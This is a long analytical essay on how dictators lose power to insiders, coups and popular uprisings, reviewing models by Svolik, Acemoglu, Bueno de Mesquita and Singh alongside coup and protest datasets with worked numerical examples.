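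Insiders removed one or two of the six rulers other than Orbán, depending on how one codes Madagascar, fewer than the four expected from Svolik's two-thirds share. Six cases are too few to establish a new pattern. If insiders were still responsible for two-thirds of forced exits, there would be about a 10% chance of two or fewer insider removals in six cases, and about a 2% chance of one or none. Both figures assume the cases are a random sample and independent of one another. But these six are the best known, and Maduro and Khamenei were removed eight weeks apart, with US forces involved both times.

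## Why a dictator's allies can remove him, and why they often fail to

Allies powerful enough to keep a dictator in office are often powerful enough to remove him. In Svolik's theory, every dictator has to control the people excluded from power and share power with those who help him do so. Svolik calls these helpers the ruling coalition, which together with the dictator holds enough power to guarantee that the regime survives. Hafez al-Assad assembled such a coalition for his son Bashar from old comrades-in-arms, businessmen and officials of the ruling Baath Party.

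Controlling the population can make power-sharing harder. Troops who can crush an opposition can also overthrow the ruler, and once he depends on them they can demand money, autonomy and a say in policy. According to Svolik, this is why Ben Ali kept Tunisia's army small and poorly equipped.

Any bargain between a dictator and his allies is fragile because no independent court can enforce it and either side may resort to violence. The allies' only effective way to deter him from taking more than his share is to threaten to replace him.

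### The ally's calculation

Svolik published his model in *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (2009) and returned to the subject in *And Then There Was One!*, the third chapter of his 2012 book. In the model, the ruler wants to gain power at his allies' expense and sometimes gets the chance, for instance by putting a relative in charge of the police. The allies see his moves imperfectly, so they cannot always tell a power grab from a routine dismissal. They must decide whether to rebel, knowing that a rebellion may fail. If they do not rebel and the move was a power grab, they face a stronger ruler next time.

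Suppose an ally gains 10 if a rebellion succeeds, loses 20 if it fails, and gets 2 by waiting. If the chance of success is *p*, rebelling is worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 30*p* − 20, to him. This is better than waiting only if *p* is above 22/30, or about 73%. At a 60% chance of success, rebelling is worth −2, so he won't rebel as long as waiting gets him more than that, even though a rebellion would probably succeed.

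| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Value of rebelling, and so the worst treatment the ally accepts |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 73% | 2 |
| 60% | −2 |
| 45% | −6.5 |
| 20% | −14 |

Now suppose the ruler dismisses the interior minister while a rebellion has a 60% chance of success. The ally will end up with −5 if this is a power grab, but keep his 2 if it is routine. Rebelling is worth −2, so he would rebel if he knew it was a grab. But if he thinks the two are equally likely, waiting is worth −1.5 on average, so he waits. By the time he is sure it was a grab, the ruler's cousin commands the police and the chance of success has fallen to 45%. Rebelling is now worth −6.5, so he accepts the −5.

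Allies can also rebel against a ruler who has taken nothing from them. Rumours may convince them that he is about to move against them, or a recession may leave him unable to pay them. In the example, if waiting becomes worth −4, the ally rebels at a 60% chance of success. Gallego and Pitchik (2003) model the effect of such economic shocks in *An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover*. Their "kingmakers" weigh the risks of a coup against what they would give up, and a bad enough shock makes it too costly for even a talented dictator to keep them loyal. Gallego and Pitchik also point out that a successful plotter may become dictator himself, so an ally may want to rebel even if the ruler treats him well.

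### From contested to established autocracy

Svolik calls a dictatorship contested as long as the ruler's allies can still check him, however imperfectly, by threatening to rebel. It becomes established when he has gained so much power that the threat is no longer credible. Svolik likens the contested kind to Machiavelli's king of France, who could not strip his barons of their privileges without endangering himself, and the established kind to the Ottoman sultan, whose ministers were his slaves.

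The worked example shows how a dictator can escape his allies' control. Each successful power grab makes a later rebellion less likely to succeed, so he can do more next time without provoking one. But he has to survive several grabs. If he needed four and had a 60% chance of surviving each, he would succeed about 13% of the time. This is why Svolik expects personal autocracy to be rare but to appear in all kinds of dictatorship.

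Stalin is his main example. When Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, he was one of several leaders of similar standing. In 1924, after Lenin's death, senior party members heard a letter in which Lenin had recommended removing Stalin from the post. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who were more worried about Leon Trotsky, helped Stalin keep it. Stalin later allied with Nikolai Bukharin to defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then drove Bukharin out of the Politburo in 1929. During the purges of the late 1930s he had Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin executed, along with many senior officers.

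By then Stalin's colleagues would not move against him even when he was weak. In June 1941, days after the German invasion, he withdrew to his country house, and members of the Politburo went to see him. Anastas Mikoyan, who was among them, recalled that Stalin seemed to expect them to arrest him. Instead, they asked him to lead the war effort.

The theory also predicts that insiders will remove contested autocrats but not established ones. However, it is hard to know beforehand which kind a ruler is. Gilli and Li (2021) include Zimbabwe among the cases in which a dictator started with a firm grip on power and later lost it. Mugabe had looked like an established autocrat after 37 years in power, but he fell to a coup. If researchers conclude from his fall that he had been contested all along, no case could count against the prediction. A fair test needs a measure of the ruler's power that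 does not depend on how he lost it.

### Why allies do not combine

Zinoviev and Kamenev had another reason for caution. Conspirators who remove a ruler then have to deal with one another. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors in which any group can eliminate the other members of a ruling coalition if it has more combined power than they do. Nobody can commit to stopping after one round of elimination, so a member joins only if he expects to survive the next.

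Suppose four men have power 3, 4, 5 and 10. The three weakest have a combined power of 12, enough to eliminate the strongest. They can trust one another afterwards because if any two of them removed the third, the stronger of the pair would then remove the weaker, so the weaker will not agree to it. The three therefore eliminate the strongest man. Acemoglu and his co-authors compare this to the fate of Lavrenty Beria, the security chief whom the other Soviet leaders eliminated after Stalin's death in 1953.

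If a fifth man is added with power 20, representing Stalin, nobody tries to remove him. The other four have 22 between them, which is enough, but Beria, who has 10, knows that he would be next, so he is safer with Stalin in power. The model simplifies by assuming that everyone knows exactly how strong everyone else is and that the stronger side always wins. But it explains why allies may leave a ruler in place even when they are sure they could defeat him, which the odds of success alone cannot explain.

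Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors give a different reason for loyalty in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call the people whose support a ruler needs his "winning coalition" and the larger pool he can draw them from the "selectorate". The ruler rewards members of the coalition with private benefits. An ally who helps a challenger take over cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger needs 100 supporters and picks them at random, the ally's chance of keeping his benefits is 1% in a pool of 10,000 people and 50% in a pool of 200. Allies who are easy to replace are therefore loyal, and the ruler can keep them with smaller benefits. A junta depends on a few senior officers who are hard to replace, which may help explain why military regimes lose their leaders so often.

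In the winning-coalition account, an ally stays loyal because he fears being left out after a successful rebellion, whereas in Svolik's model he fears that the rebellion will fail. Both fears can hold the same person back. The winning-coalition account explains change less well because, as Gehlbach and colleagues note, it takes institutions as given and works out their consequences. Stalin's colleagues belonged to a mass party throughout, but they lost their ability to restrain him. A defender of the account could answer that Stalin came to need fewer people, but would then have to explain how he reduced that number, which is the question Svolik's model addresses.

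### Personalization

*How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) argues that personalization, the concentration of power in one man's hands, depends on the group that seized power, especially on whether its members can act together.

In a military regime many officers command armed men, so they can credibly threaten to depose a ruler who ignores them. But the threat gives him a reason to consult them only if they can also promise to support him when he does. The commanders of a disciplined army can make that promise because their juniors obey them. In a factionalized army, a junior officer may stage a coup whatever the generals have agreed, so the ruler gains little from sharing power with them. Geddes's earlier paper, *How Autocrats Defend Themselves Against Armed Rivals* (2009), likewise concludes that a dictator who faces a professional military does best to share power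 with it, while other rulers may prefer defences such as rival armed forces.

Geddes and colleagues therefore expect dictatorships to differ from the first day, before any ruler has had time for a series of power grabs. The group behind Turkey's 1980 coup was hard to divide because General Kenan Evren led it together with the rest of the high command. Svolik would expect even a group this cohesive to face some risk, since it can still misread the ruler's moves. The two accounts are broadly compatible, because cohesion raises the chance that a rebellion will succeed. In the worked example, an ally whose rebellion has a 90% chance of success accepts nothing worse than 7.

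### How a ruler's rise predicts his fall

If rebellions depend on what rivals believe about a ruler's strength, rulers who have proved their strength should face fewer of them. Sudduth and Bell (2018) tested this in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, with data on 773 people who took over non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016 and held power for at least a week. They compared leaders who had overthrown a whole regime, through a rebellion, a popular uprising or a regime change coup, with leaders who had come to power in other ways. For each year in office, they estimated a leader's chances of staying, dying, resigning voluntarily or being removed. They estimated separate chances of removal by challengers trying to overthrow the regime, by assassins or foreign states, and by members of the leader's own coalition.

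Leaders who had overthrown a regime were three to five times less likely to lose power by force than those who had taken office through a reshuffle or an emergency appointment. The advantage applied to challenges from outside the coalition, and it disappeared after eight or nine years. By then a ruler may have different supporters. Omar al-Bashir, for example, took power in Sudan with the backing of Islamists such as Hassan al-Turabi, whom he later jailed.

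Taking power by force gave rulers little protection from their own coalitions. From about the third year, leaders who had overthrown a regime faced a lower risk from insiders than those who came to power through a reshuffle. Sudduth and Bell discount this difference because proof of strength should matter most at the start. The difference would fit Svolik's theory if these leaders used their first years to weaken their allies, but the study does not test that.

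Sudduth and Bell's data also raise doubts about whether the "insiders" who remove dictators had shared power with them. Of the 270 forced exits they list, 102 (38%) were reshuffling coups or legal removals such as impeachment, and 66 (24%) were regime change coups. Together these make up 62%, close to Svolik's two-thirds. But Svolik counts regime change coups as removals by insiders, while Sudduth and Bell treat them as challenges from outside the ruling coalition. A colonel who has never met the dictator, let alone shared power with him, can be an insider in Svolik's sense. Allies who had helped the dictator govern may therefore account for fewer than half of forced exits.

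### Councils, parties and legislatures

Ruling councils can help allies with one of their problems, the ruler's secrecy. When a politburo or junta meets regularly, its members learn what the ruler is doing, and a misunderstanding is less likely to lead to an unnecessary rebellion. Rules about membership, procedure and terms of office also make violations easy to recognise. If a ruler cancels meetings or stays beyond his term, all his allies see it at the same time. In the worked example, a council that had to approve the minister's dismissal could have exposed the power grab while a rebellion still had a 60% chance of success.

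Detection does not restrain a dictator unless his allies can punish what they detect. Boix and Svolik (2009) argue that such bodies restrain a ruler only while the threat of rebellion behind them is credible. Svolik uses this to explain why collective leadership worked in China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, who led evenly balanced coalitions, but failed to restrain Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping, who each had a far larger following than any colleague. Events since his book are consistent with this explanation. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi Jinping to stay on. Senior officials could all see this happening, but none of them stopped it.

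Parties can make the ruler's promises more believable by controlling careers. In *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, Beatriz Magaloni argues that a power-sharing deal is credible if the party, rather than the ruler, controls access to office, and if its members expect it to last. An ally who can count on promotion has less reason to plot against the ruler. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* gives Tanzania as an example of genuine power-sharing, with a two-term limit, a working cabinet and a vice-president who takes over if the president dies.

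Sharing power is risky for the ruler because an ally with real control of a ministry or military command is better placed to rebel, which Paine calls the threat-enhancing effect. But without this effect, the ruler's promise would mean little, because nobody could punish him for breaking it.

The best-known statistical evidence for the value of such institutions has a serious weakness. In *Elite Co-optation, Repression, and Coups in Autocracies*, Bove and Rivera (2015) counted 134 coups in 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004. After allowing for income, growth, protest, past coups, military spending and type of regime, they estimated that the yearly risk of a coup was almost seven times higher in autocracies without an elected legislature. They suggest that a legislature lets elites bargain over policy, gives reformers an alternative to plotting, and helps the ruler identify discontented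 allies. Identifying discontented allies helps the ruler against them, as AI monitoring of officials might, whereas Svolik's councils help the allies watch the ruler.

A sevenfold difference in coup risk between dictatorships with and without an elected legislature is hard to believe. Sudduth disputes the usual view of these institutions in *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*. She argues that parties and legislatures can deter plotters who want to replace the leader within the regime, but not those who want to overthrow the regime, since nobody can do that by bargaining inside its institutions. By her count, fewer than 38% of coup attempts are the kind institutions can deter. Even if a legislature prevented all of those, the risk without one would be only about 1.6 times as high. For a sevenfold difference, about six in seven coups in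 dictatorships without an elected legislature would have to be of that kind.

Part of the gap probably exists because secure rulers are more willing to hold elections, and because officers who seize power often close the legislature and then face coups themselves. Bove and Rivera checked for this and found that coups did not predict the absence of a legislature, and that legislatures still predicted fewer coups up to three years later. These results make simple reverse causation less likely, but a regime's underlying stability could still explain both why it has a legislature and why it faces fewer coups.

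### Purges and quieter methods

Bove and Rivera also found that purges raise the risk of a coup, and that more purges raise it further. An ally who expects to be purged next has little to lose by rebelling. In the worked example, if waiting means prison, valued at −15, he rebels whenever his chance of success is above 17%.

The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on legislatures. Bove and Rivera's measure of purges comes from reports in the *New York Times* and includes the jailing or execution of opponents who never belonged to the regime. Purges two and three years earlier had a statistically clear effect, but purges in the previous year did not.

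Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge when their rivals are temporarily unable to organise a coup, rather than when the danger is greatest. Stalin fits this pattern, since he killed Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin years after they had lost power. If Sudduth is right, purges should tend to happen when the risk of a coup is low, so a simple comparison would make them look safer than they are. Bove and Rivera still found a higher risk, which may mean that purges are very dangerous, or that their measure partly reflects general political turmoil.

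Many rulers can manage their allies without imprisoning or executing them. Baturo and Olar (2026) study dismissals and reshuffles as well as purges, and conclude that autocrats' survival depends on more mundane management of elites than accounts centred on conflict suggest. A minister sent abroad as an ambassador loses his influence in the capital but keeps a salary and the hope of returning, so he still has something to lose by joining a plot.

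## Why a coup needs soldiers who obey the plotters

In models of power-sharing, an ally weighs his chance of success before he rebels, but the models take that chance as given. In practice, it depends largely on people outside the top leadership: the officers who command troops in the capital, the palace guards and the men under them. Removal by insiders therefore seems to be partly a form of the enforcer check, because it works only when the armed men who are supposed to protect the ruler fail to do so.

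If a ruler refuses to leave, somebody has to force him out. That takes armed people, unless he can see that no armed people will defend him. An insider can therefore oust him only if enough enforcers join the insider or stand aside. Some rulers do give up from exhaustion or because they accept that they have lost a vote, but a ruler who knows he could fight and win has much less reason to.

Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies how rulers prevent coups, says in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that a coup involves force or the threat of it, which usually has to come from the regular military. Mugabe's fall in Zimbabwe fits this account. Pew Research Center (2017) reports that his detention was accompanied by arrests of top officials, army control of the state broadcaster, roadblocks on major roads and armoured vehicles in Harare. His party dismissed him as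 its leader only afterwards.

### How officers choose a side

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some coups succeed and others fail. He collected data on attempts between 1950 and 2000 and studied eight of them closely. Seven were in Ghana, where he interviewed officers from both sides, and the eighth was in Moscow in August 1991.

Orbach (2017) reports in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed said their politics had little to do with which side they chose. They wanted to end up on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers' sake. Singh rejects the common views of a coup as a battle won by the stronger or more skilful side, or as an election in which officers back the side they agree with.

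Singh concludes that a coup is a coordination game. Everyone has reason to do what the others do, and so acts on a guess about what they will do, as Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains. Guessing is hard during a coup, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous a wrong guess can be.

Suppose ten army units of equal strength are stationed around a capital, and a colonel who commands one of them rebels. Each of the other nine commanders will join once he believes that enough units have rebelled. One commander needs one unit, another needs two, two need four, and the remaining five need five, six, seven, eight and nine respectively. The first commander joins the colonel, which makes two units, and the second makes three. Everyone else is waiting for at least four, so the coup stalls and the colonel goes to prison.

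Now suppose the colonel captures the radio station and falsely convinces the other commanders that five units have joined. The five commanders who need five or fewer then come out, which brings the real total to six. The commander waiting for six follows, then the one waiting for seven, and soon all ten units are in. A general might not need to lie. If he starts with the same single unit but can also order out one of the two commanders waiting for four, the total climbs to four and the rest follow.

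The example shows why plotters hurry to the radio station and why Singh thinks the content of the broadcast matters so much. They should use it to announce that they have already won and that everyone important supports them, rather than to explain why they are right.

Orbach, a historian of military revolts in Germany and Japan, doubts that ideology and civilians matter as little as Singh claims. On 20 July 1944, the officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Few believed them once the radio announced that Hitler was alive, because both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow their generals against him. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some senior generals leaned toward supporting them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In Turkey in 2016,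 the plotters seized a television station, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached the public by mobile phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

These cases weaken Singh's dismissal of ideology and civilians more than his coordination theory. German soldiers' devotion to Hitler mattered partly because each officer expected it to decide what the other units would do. An emperor, or a president speaking by phone, can also change such expectations. Orbach's objection to the evidence is harder to answer. Seven of Singh's eight close studies are from Ghana, so he may have described that country's army better than armies in general.

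### Generals, colonels and captains

A plotter's rank affects how easily he can make a coup look certain to succeed. Singh separates coup attempts by whether they come from the top of the military (usually led by generals), the middle ranks (majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels) or the bottom (captains, lieutenants, sergeants and enlisted men). The middle ranks directly command the fighting units. Generals are further from the troops, but they can sound out other commanders and control what those commanders hear. Captains and sergeants have little of either advantage.

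Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, classify plotters by their place in politics instead. In their Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, elite officers already belong to the political leadership, as defence ministers, service chiefs or junta members, and combat officers do not. The Egyptian colonel Gamal Abdel Nasser appears in both groups. He led a combat officer coup against the monarchy in 1952, although a general took part. In 1954, as a member of the ruling junta, he led an elite officer coup against that general.

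The dataset has 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 (48%) succeeded. Combat officers led 286 of the attempts (60%) but only about 83 of the successful ones, because they succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 76.4% for elite officers. A version of the dataset that runs to 2018 has 475 attempts, of which junior officers led 58% and about half succeeded.

Datasets that classify plotters by rank alone give different results. In Albrecht and colleagues' comparison, colonels and lower ranks led 42% of the attempts in Singh's data and 46% of those in De Bruin's. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2023) likewise finds that high-ranking officers are the largest group among the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a general without a political post counts as a senior officer under one scheme and a combat officer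 under the other, and the largest of several groups may not be a majority.

The gap between 76% and 29% also does not prove that high rank helps coups succeed. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of failing. On this view, the success rate measures how much risk they will accept. The ally in the earlier example, who had more to lose than to gain, rebelled only if his chance of success was above 73%. A captain who would gain 30 or lose 10, and gets nothing by waiting, rebels at anything above 25%. If each moved as soon as it was worthwhile, the ally would succeed far more often than the captain, even if his rank did not help him carry out the coup.

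Capozza uses the same reasoning to explain why the overall success rate stays near one-half even as coups become rarer. The rate has varied widely over shorter periods. Pew Research Center reported that a quarter of the 24 attempts between 2010 and November 2017 had succeeded. Roughly two in three African attempts since 2020 have succeeded.

### Rival forces

Rulers know that their safety depends on what officers expect one another to do, and many reorganise their forces accordingly. Counterbalancing, a common form of coup-proofing, divides armed power among competing organisations. These include presidential guards, militarised police forces and militias, which answer to the ruler or the interior ministry rather than to the army's commanders and have access to the places that plotters need to seize.

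*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) used data on security forces across countries and sixteen case studies, and found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the army with separate security forces. One possible reason is that commanders of separate forces seldom meet, so they have trouble agreeing on a plot. The other is that a rival force has its own motive to fight a coup, since a junta drawn from the army may disband it. The case studies, twelve of failed coups and four of successful ones, support the second reason much more strongly, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

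In the ten-unit example, suppose a presidential guard makes clear that it will resist, and each commander now wants to see two more units join than before. The colonel again claims on the radio that five have joined. This time only two commanders join him, for a total of three units, and the others can see that he was lying.

Counterbalancing does not stop officers from attempting coups. De Bruin found no fewer attempts against rulers who used it, and the odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Regular officers may resent a rival that takes money and status from them. But De Bruin concedes that rulers may create new forces when they already expect a coup, which would also explain the rise.

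The kind of force may matter too. Kwame Nkrumah created a presidential guard in Ghana and Modibo Keïta built up a militia in Mali, and soldiers overthrew both. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba relied on paramilitary police and survived. De Bruin's wider data only partly fit these four cases. New militias and new intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt, but neither presidential guards nor militarised police had a clear effect. Armed rivals to the army also make a coup more likely to turn into a civil war. The Dominican Republic's 1963 coup was bloodless, but its 1965 coup led to a civil war.

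Albrecht and Eibl (2018) conclude from data on the Middle East and North Africa that the best defence against a coup also depends on who is plotting it. They argue that elite and combat officers differ in their motives and in their ability to organise.

De Bruin's main finding is that coups fail more often when a ruler has extra armed men with a reason to resist. This supports the claim that insiders need enforcers to remove a ruler, because the extra men would not have this effect if insiders could succeed without enforcers. A ruler who counterbalances still depends on enforcers, unless machines replace them, but he makes it harder for any one group of them to bring him down.

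### Khrushchev and Bourguiba

Some plotters never need to bring out troops. De Bruin notes that if they coordinate thoroughly beforehand, they may just announce that they have taken power. Khrushchev's removal in 1964, which Svolik gives as an example of a coup, took place in party meetings. His colleagues called him back from holiday, and the party's ruling Presidium criticised him at length before the Central Committee approved his departure.

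The enforcers were still involved. Vladimir Semichastny, chairman of the KGB, which supplied Khrushchev's bodyguards, had joined the plot. He met Khrushchev at the airport when he flew back to Moscow and, by his own account, had the guards at Khrushchev's homes replaced. The defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, knew of the plan and did not bring the army to Khrushchev's defence.

Khrushchev had survived a similar challenge in June 1957, when a majority of the Presidium voted to remove him. He refused to go, insisting that only the Central Committee could dismiss him. The defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, and the head of the KGB, Ivan Serov, supported him. Military aircraft brought Central Committee members to Moscow, where they overturned the Presidium's decision. When most of the Presidium turned against Khrushchev again in 1964, he no longer had the army and the KGB behind him.

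The comparison is imperfect because in 1964 the plotters had also won over much of the Central Committee in advance. Khrushchev might have lost the vote even with Malinovsky and Semichastny on his side. The vote may also have influenced the enforcers. Commanders who want to be on the winning side can judge who is likely to win from a party vote as well as from a radio broadcast, so a vote can have the same effect as the false announcement in the ten-unit example.

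Ben Ali relied on armed men as well as the medical report to remove Bourguiba in 1987. He was a general who had run military security and later the national police, and he was still interior minister when he became prime minister. On the night of 6 November the National Guard, commanded by his ally Habib Ammar, secured the presidential palace in Carthage, which left Bourguiba with no way to resist. Ben Ali announced the change on the radio the next morning. The doctors' signatures on the report made it easier for officials and officers to accept him as president.

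### Moscow, August 1991

The plotters of 1991 commanded far more force than Ben Ali did, but their coup failed. Their emergency committee included the defence minister, the interior minister and the chairman of the KGB, and they held Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, opposed them from the parliament building in Moscow.

Singh argues, in Orbach's summary, that Yeltsin's side won by misinformation. They persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men without support, and that soldiers were deserting them in great numbers. The plotters themselves became almost certain that their troops would not obey, so they called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup soon collapsed.

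It is harder to establish whether the troops would have refused. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's assault unit, said afterwards that they had been unwilling to storm the building, but everyone had a reason to say that once the coup had failed. The plotters' doubts were enough to stop them. They formally commanded the army, the police and the KGB but could not count on the men to obey, which is strong evidence that rank alone is not enough for a coup to succeed.

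### Following a plotter and refusing an order

Some removals involve no soldiers. On a count from Svolik's leader data, the military took part in 82.5% of cases in which a ruler lost power to rivals within the elite. Applied to his 205 insider removals, that rate would leave about 36 without military involvement. The number without any enforcers must be smaller, because secret police and civilian security forces also count as enforcers, as Khrushchev's case shows.

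Attempts led by civilians seem to be rarer still. Powell and Thyne, who include civilian plotters, list 475 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Albrecht and colleagues, who accept only military plotters, dropped 34 of these, some because the evidence was poor or the event was a mutiny. By their count, civilians led at most about 7% of the listed attempts.

The claim would be impossible to refute if both tanks at the palace and quiet barracks counted as evidence for it. A counterexample would be a ruler whose colleagues removed him by a vote even though he had called on his guards and they were able and willing to fight for him. None of the cases above fits that description. In Moscow in 1957, the army supported the ruler and the vote to remove him failed.

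A more serious objection is that even if coups need enforcers, this doesn't make the enforcers a check on the ruler. A private who drives a general's tank to the palace is obeying his superior, as he did the day before. After the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey, many conscripts said their officers had told them they were going on an exercise. Four or five commanders may decide whether to turn on the ruler, and some of them may be the allies with whom he shares power. The enforcers' check is then hard to distinguish from the allies' check.

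It helps to separate three things that enforcers can do to a ruler.

| What enforcers do | Whose decision it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to repress | Soldiers facing a crowd, or officers who doubt that their men will fire | Romania, 1989 |
| Decline to defend the ruler | Guards and commanders near him | Soviet Union, 1964 |
| Join his removal | Often a few commanders, whose men follow orders | Tunisia, 1987; Zimbabwe, 2017 |

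Soldiers directly limit what a ruler can do to the population only when they refuse to repress it. Such a refusal can also stop plotters, as the Moscow committee feared in 1991. Guards who decline to defend a ruler limit how long he stays in office, but they may have obeyed his every order until then. Soldiers who help remove him go further and make their weapons available to someone else.

The person who takes power in a coup may be a worse ruler. The coup that removed Bourguiba gave Tunisia 23 years of Ben Ali, and the one that removed Egypt's monarchy led to Nasser. Coups also remove elected presidents, such as Allende in Chile. If Singh is right that officers mostly back the side they expect to win, they will not abandon a brutal ruler any sooner than a mild one, unless his brutality makes them doubt that he will last.

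Insiders therefore need enforcers in the great majority of removals, and probably in most of those without visible troops. So a dictator has to keep his armed men from expecting his fall. He can do that by paying them well and setting them against one another, without treating anyone else better.

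## Popular uprisings and what soldiers do in them

An unarmed crowd cannot overpower soldiers who are willing to shoot, but it can make a country ungovernable and force soldiers to choose whether to shoot. In *Going, going, gone?*, Gleditsch, Olar and Radean distinguish two ways protest endangers a ruler. People who stop complying make it harder for him to govern, and the unrest makes members of his coalition more likely to abandon him.

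Police handle most uprisings at first. They can arrest or beat a few thousand demonstrators, but they can't clear several hundred thousand people from a capital while strikes shut down other cities. The ruler must then concede, leave or call in the army. If he calls in the army, his generals have to guess whether their men will obey an order to fire. If conscripts refuse in public, everyone sees how weak the ruler is, so a general may prefer not to give the order.

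In the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth names shifts in loyalty, especially among security forces, as one of four things a successful nonviolent campaign needs. *The Extent of Military Involvement in Nonviolent, Civilian Revolts and Their Aftermath* concludes that protests can bring down regimes, but usually only if the military permits it.

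### Forty endgames

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) surveys what armies did between 1946 and 2014 in "dictator's endgames", uprisings that threatened an autocrat's survival. The military can repress the protesters with large-scale violence, take power itself, or shift its loyalty. It can shift its loyalty either by staying in barracks, as the East German army did in 1989, or by openly siding with the crowd, as the Philippine armed forces did in 1986.

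The researchers began with 79 mainly nonviolent campaigns that demanded a change of leader or regime, and dropped those in which the government had used little or no repression. They then studied the remaining cases in autocracies one by one and kept the 40 in which the protests endangered the regime and the police had failed to contain them.

| What the military did | Endgames | Ruler out of office within a year |
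|---|---|---|
| Repressed the protests | 19 | 12 (63%) |
| Shifted its loyalty | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Took power | 6 | 6 (100%) |

Armies most often responded to uprisings with repression, but most of the rulers they defended fell anyway. Of the 40 rulers, 31 lost office within a year. Among those whose armies shifted loyalty, only Ramiz Alia of Albania and Didier Ratsiraka of Madagascar lasted longer. Both made concessions and left office after their side lost an election.

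These figures do not give the odds that an uprising will succeed. The survey leaves out protests that the police crushed without the army's help, and rulers who gave in before using much force. It also measures whether the ruler lost power, which may not be what the protesters wanted. Poland's party leader Władysław Gomułka fell after the army shot striking shipyard workers in 1970, but the Communist Party stayed in power for almost two more decades.

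### Which armies repress

The appendix to the survey lists features of each regime, army and protest movement. The table below gives the number of endgames in which the military repressed the protests, with and without each feature.

| Feature | Repressed where present | Repressed where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Military regime | 9 of 12 (75%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Officers recruited by ethnicity, religion, region or family | 11 of 17 (65%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
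| Army already involved in serious abuses | 14 of 25 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Rival security force watching the army | 12 of 28 (43%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Socially diverse protest movement | 15 of 34 (44%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |

Officers who run the government are defending their own power when they repress. Selective recruitment gives soldiers in civilian regimes a similar stake. The Assads filled sensitive posts in the Syrian army with relatives and fellow Alawites, a religious minority that had reason to fear a change of government. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruited Sunnis from abroad to police a mostly Shia population. Soldiers who have already tortured or killed for a ruler may fear prosecution if he falls.

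In *The "dictator's endgame"*, Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer offer an explanation for all three patterns: generals defend a ruler when their own safety and income depend on his survival. But Argentina and China are exceptions. Argentina's armed forces had murdered thousands of people, yet gave up power after losing the Falklands War in 1982. The Chinese army had no comparable record of abuses before it shot demonstrators in Beijing in 1989.

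Forty cases are also too few to separate these influences or to rule out chance. If selective recruitment made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the expected direction about 6% of the time. For past abuses, the figure is about 14%.

Counterbalancing the army with rival forces makes coups less likely to succeed but, more surprisingly, did not make armies more willing to defend the ruler against a crowd. Regular officers who resent a favoured rival force may see little reason to kill for the ruler who created it. The differences for counterbalancing and diverse movements are small enough to be due to chance, and Croissant and colleagues rightly put little weight on a movement's diversity as a predictor.

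### Defection and success in a larger dataset

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 article by Stephan and Chenoweth, uses a much broader set of 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, including armed rebellions and movements against foreign occupation as well as uprisings against dictators. It defines security-force defection as a large-scale, systematic failure to carry out the regime's orders, which excludes routine desertions by individuals.

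Their most striking estimate is that defections multiply a nonviolent campaign's chance of success relative to failure by 46. This is a ratio of relative risks, which are much like odds, and not a ratio of probabilities. If a campaign without defections is three times as likely to fail as to succeed, it has a 25% chance of success, ignoring partial successes. With defections, success becomes about fifteen times as likely as failure, which is a 94% chance. The estimate comes from only 94 campaigns, so its exact size means little. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, E-International Relations' review of the book that followed in 2011, gives a more modest figure, with defections raising the probability of success by 60 per cent.

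Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns in the article. Nearly half therefore succeeded without a large-scale breakdown in obedience, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that troops must defect for a campaign to succeed. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians sometimes change sides when the security forces do not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

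They also warn that their data don't record the order of events and so can't establish causation. Their measure includes any defection up to the end of the campaign, so some soldiers may have changed sides because the opposition was already winning. Nonviolent methods also had no statistically clear effect on defection. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, still describe the evidence for such an effect as limited and mixed, partly because researchers lump different kinds of disloyalty together.

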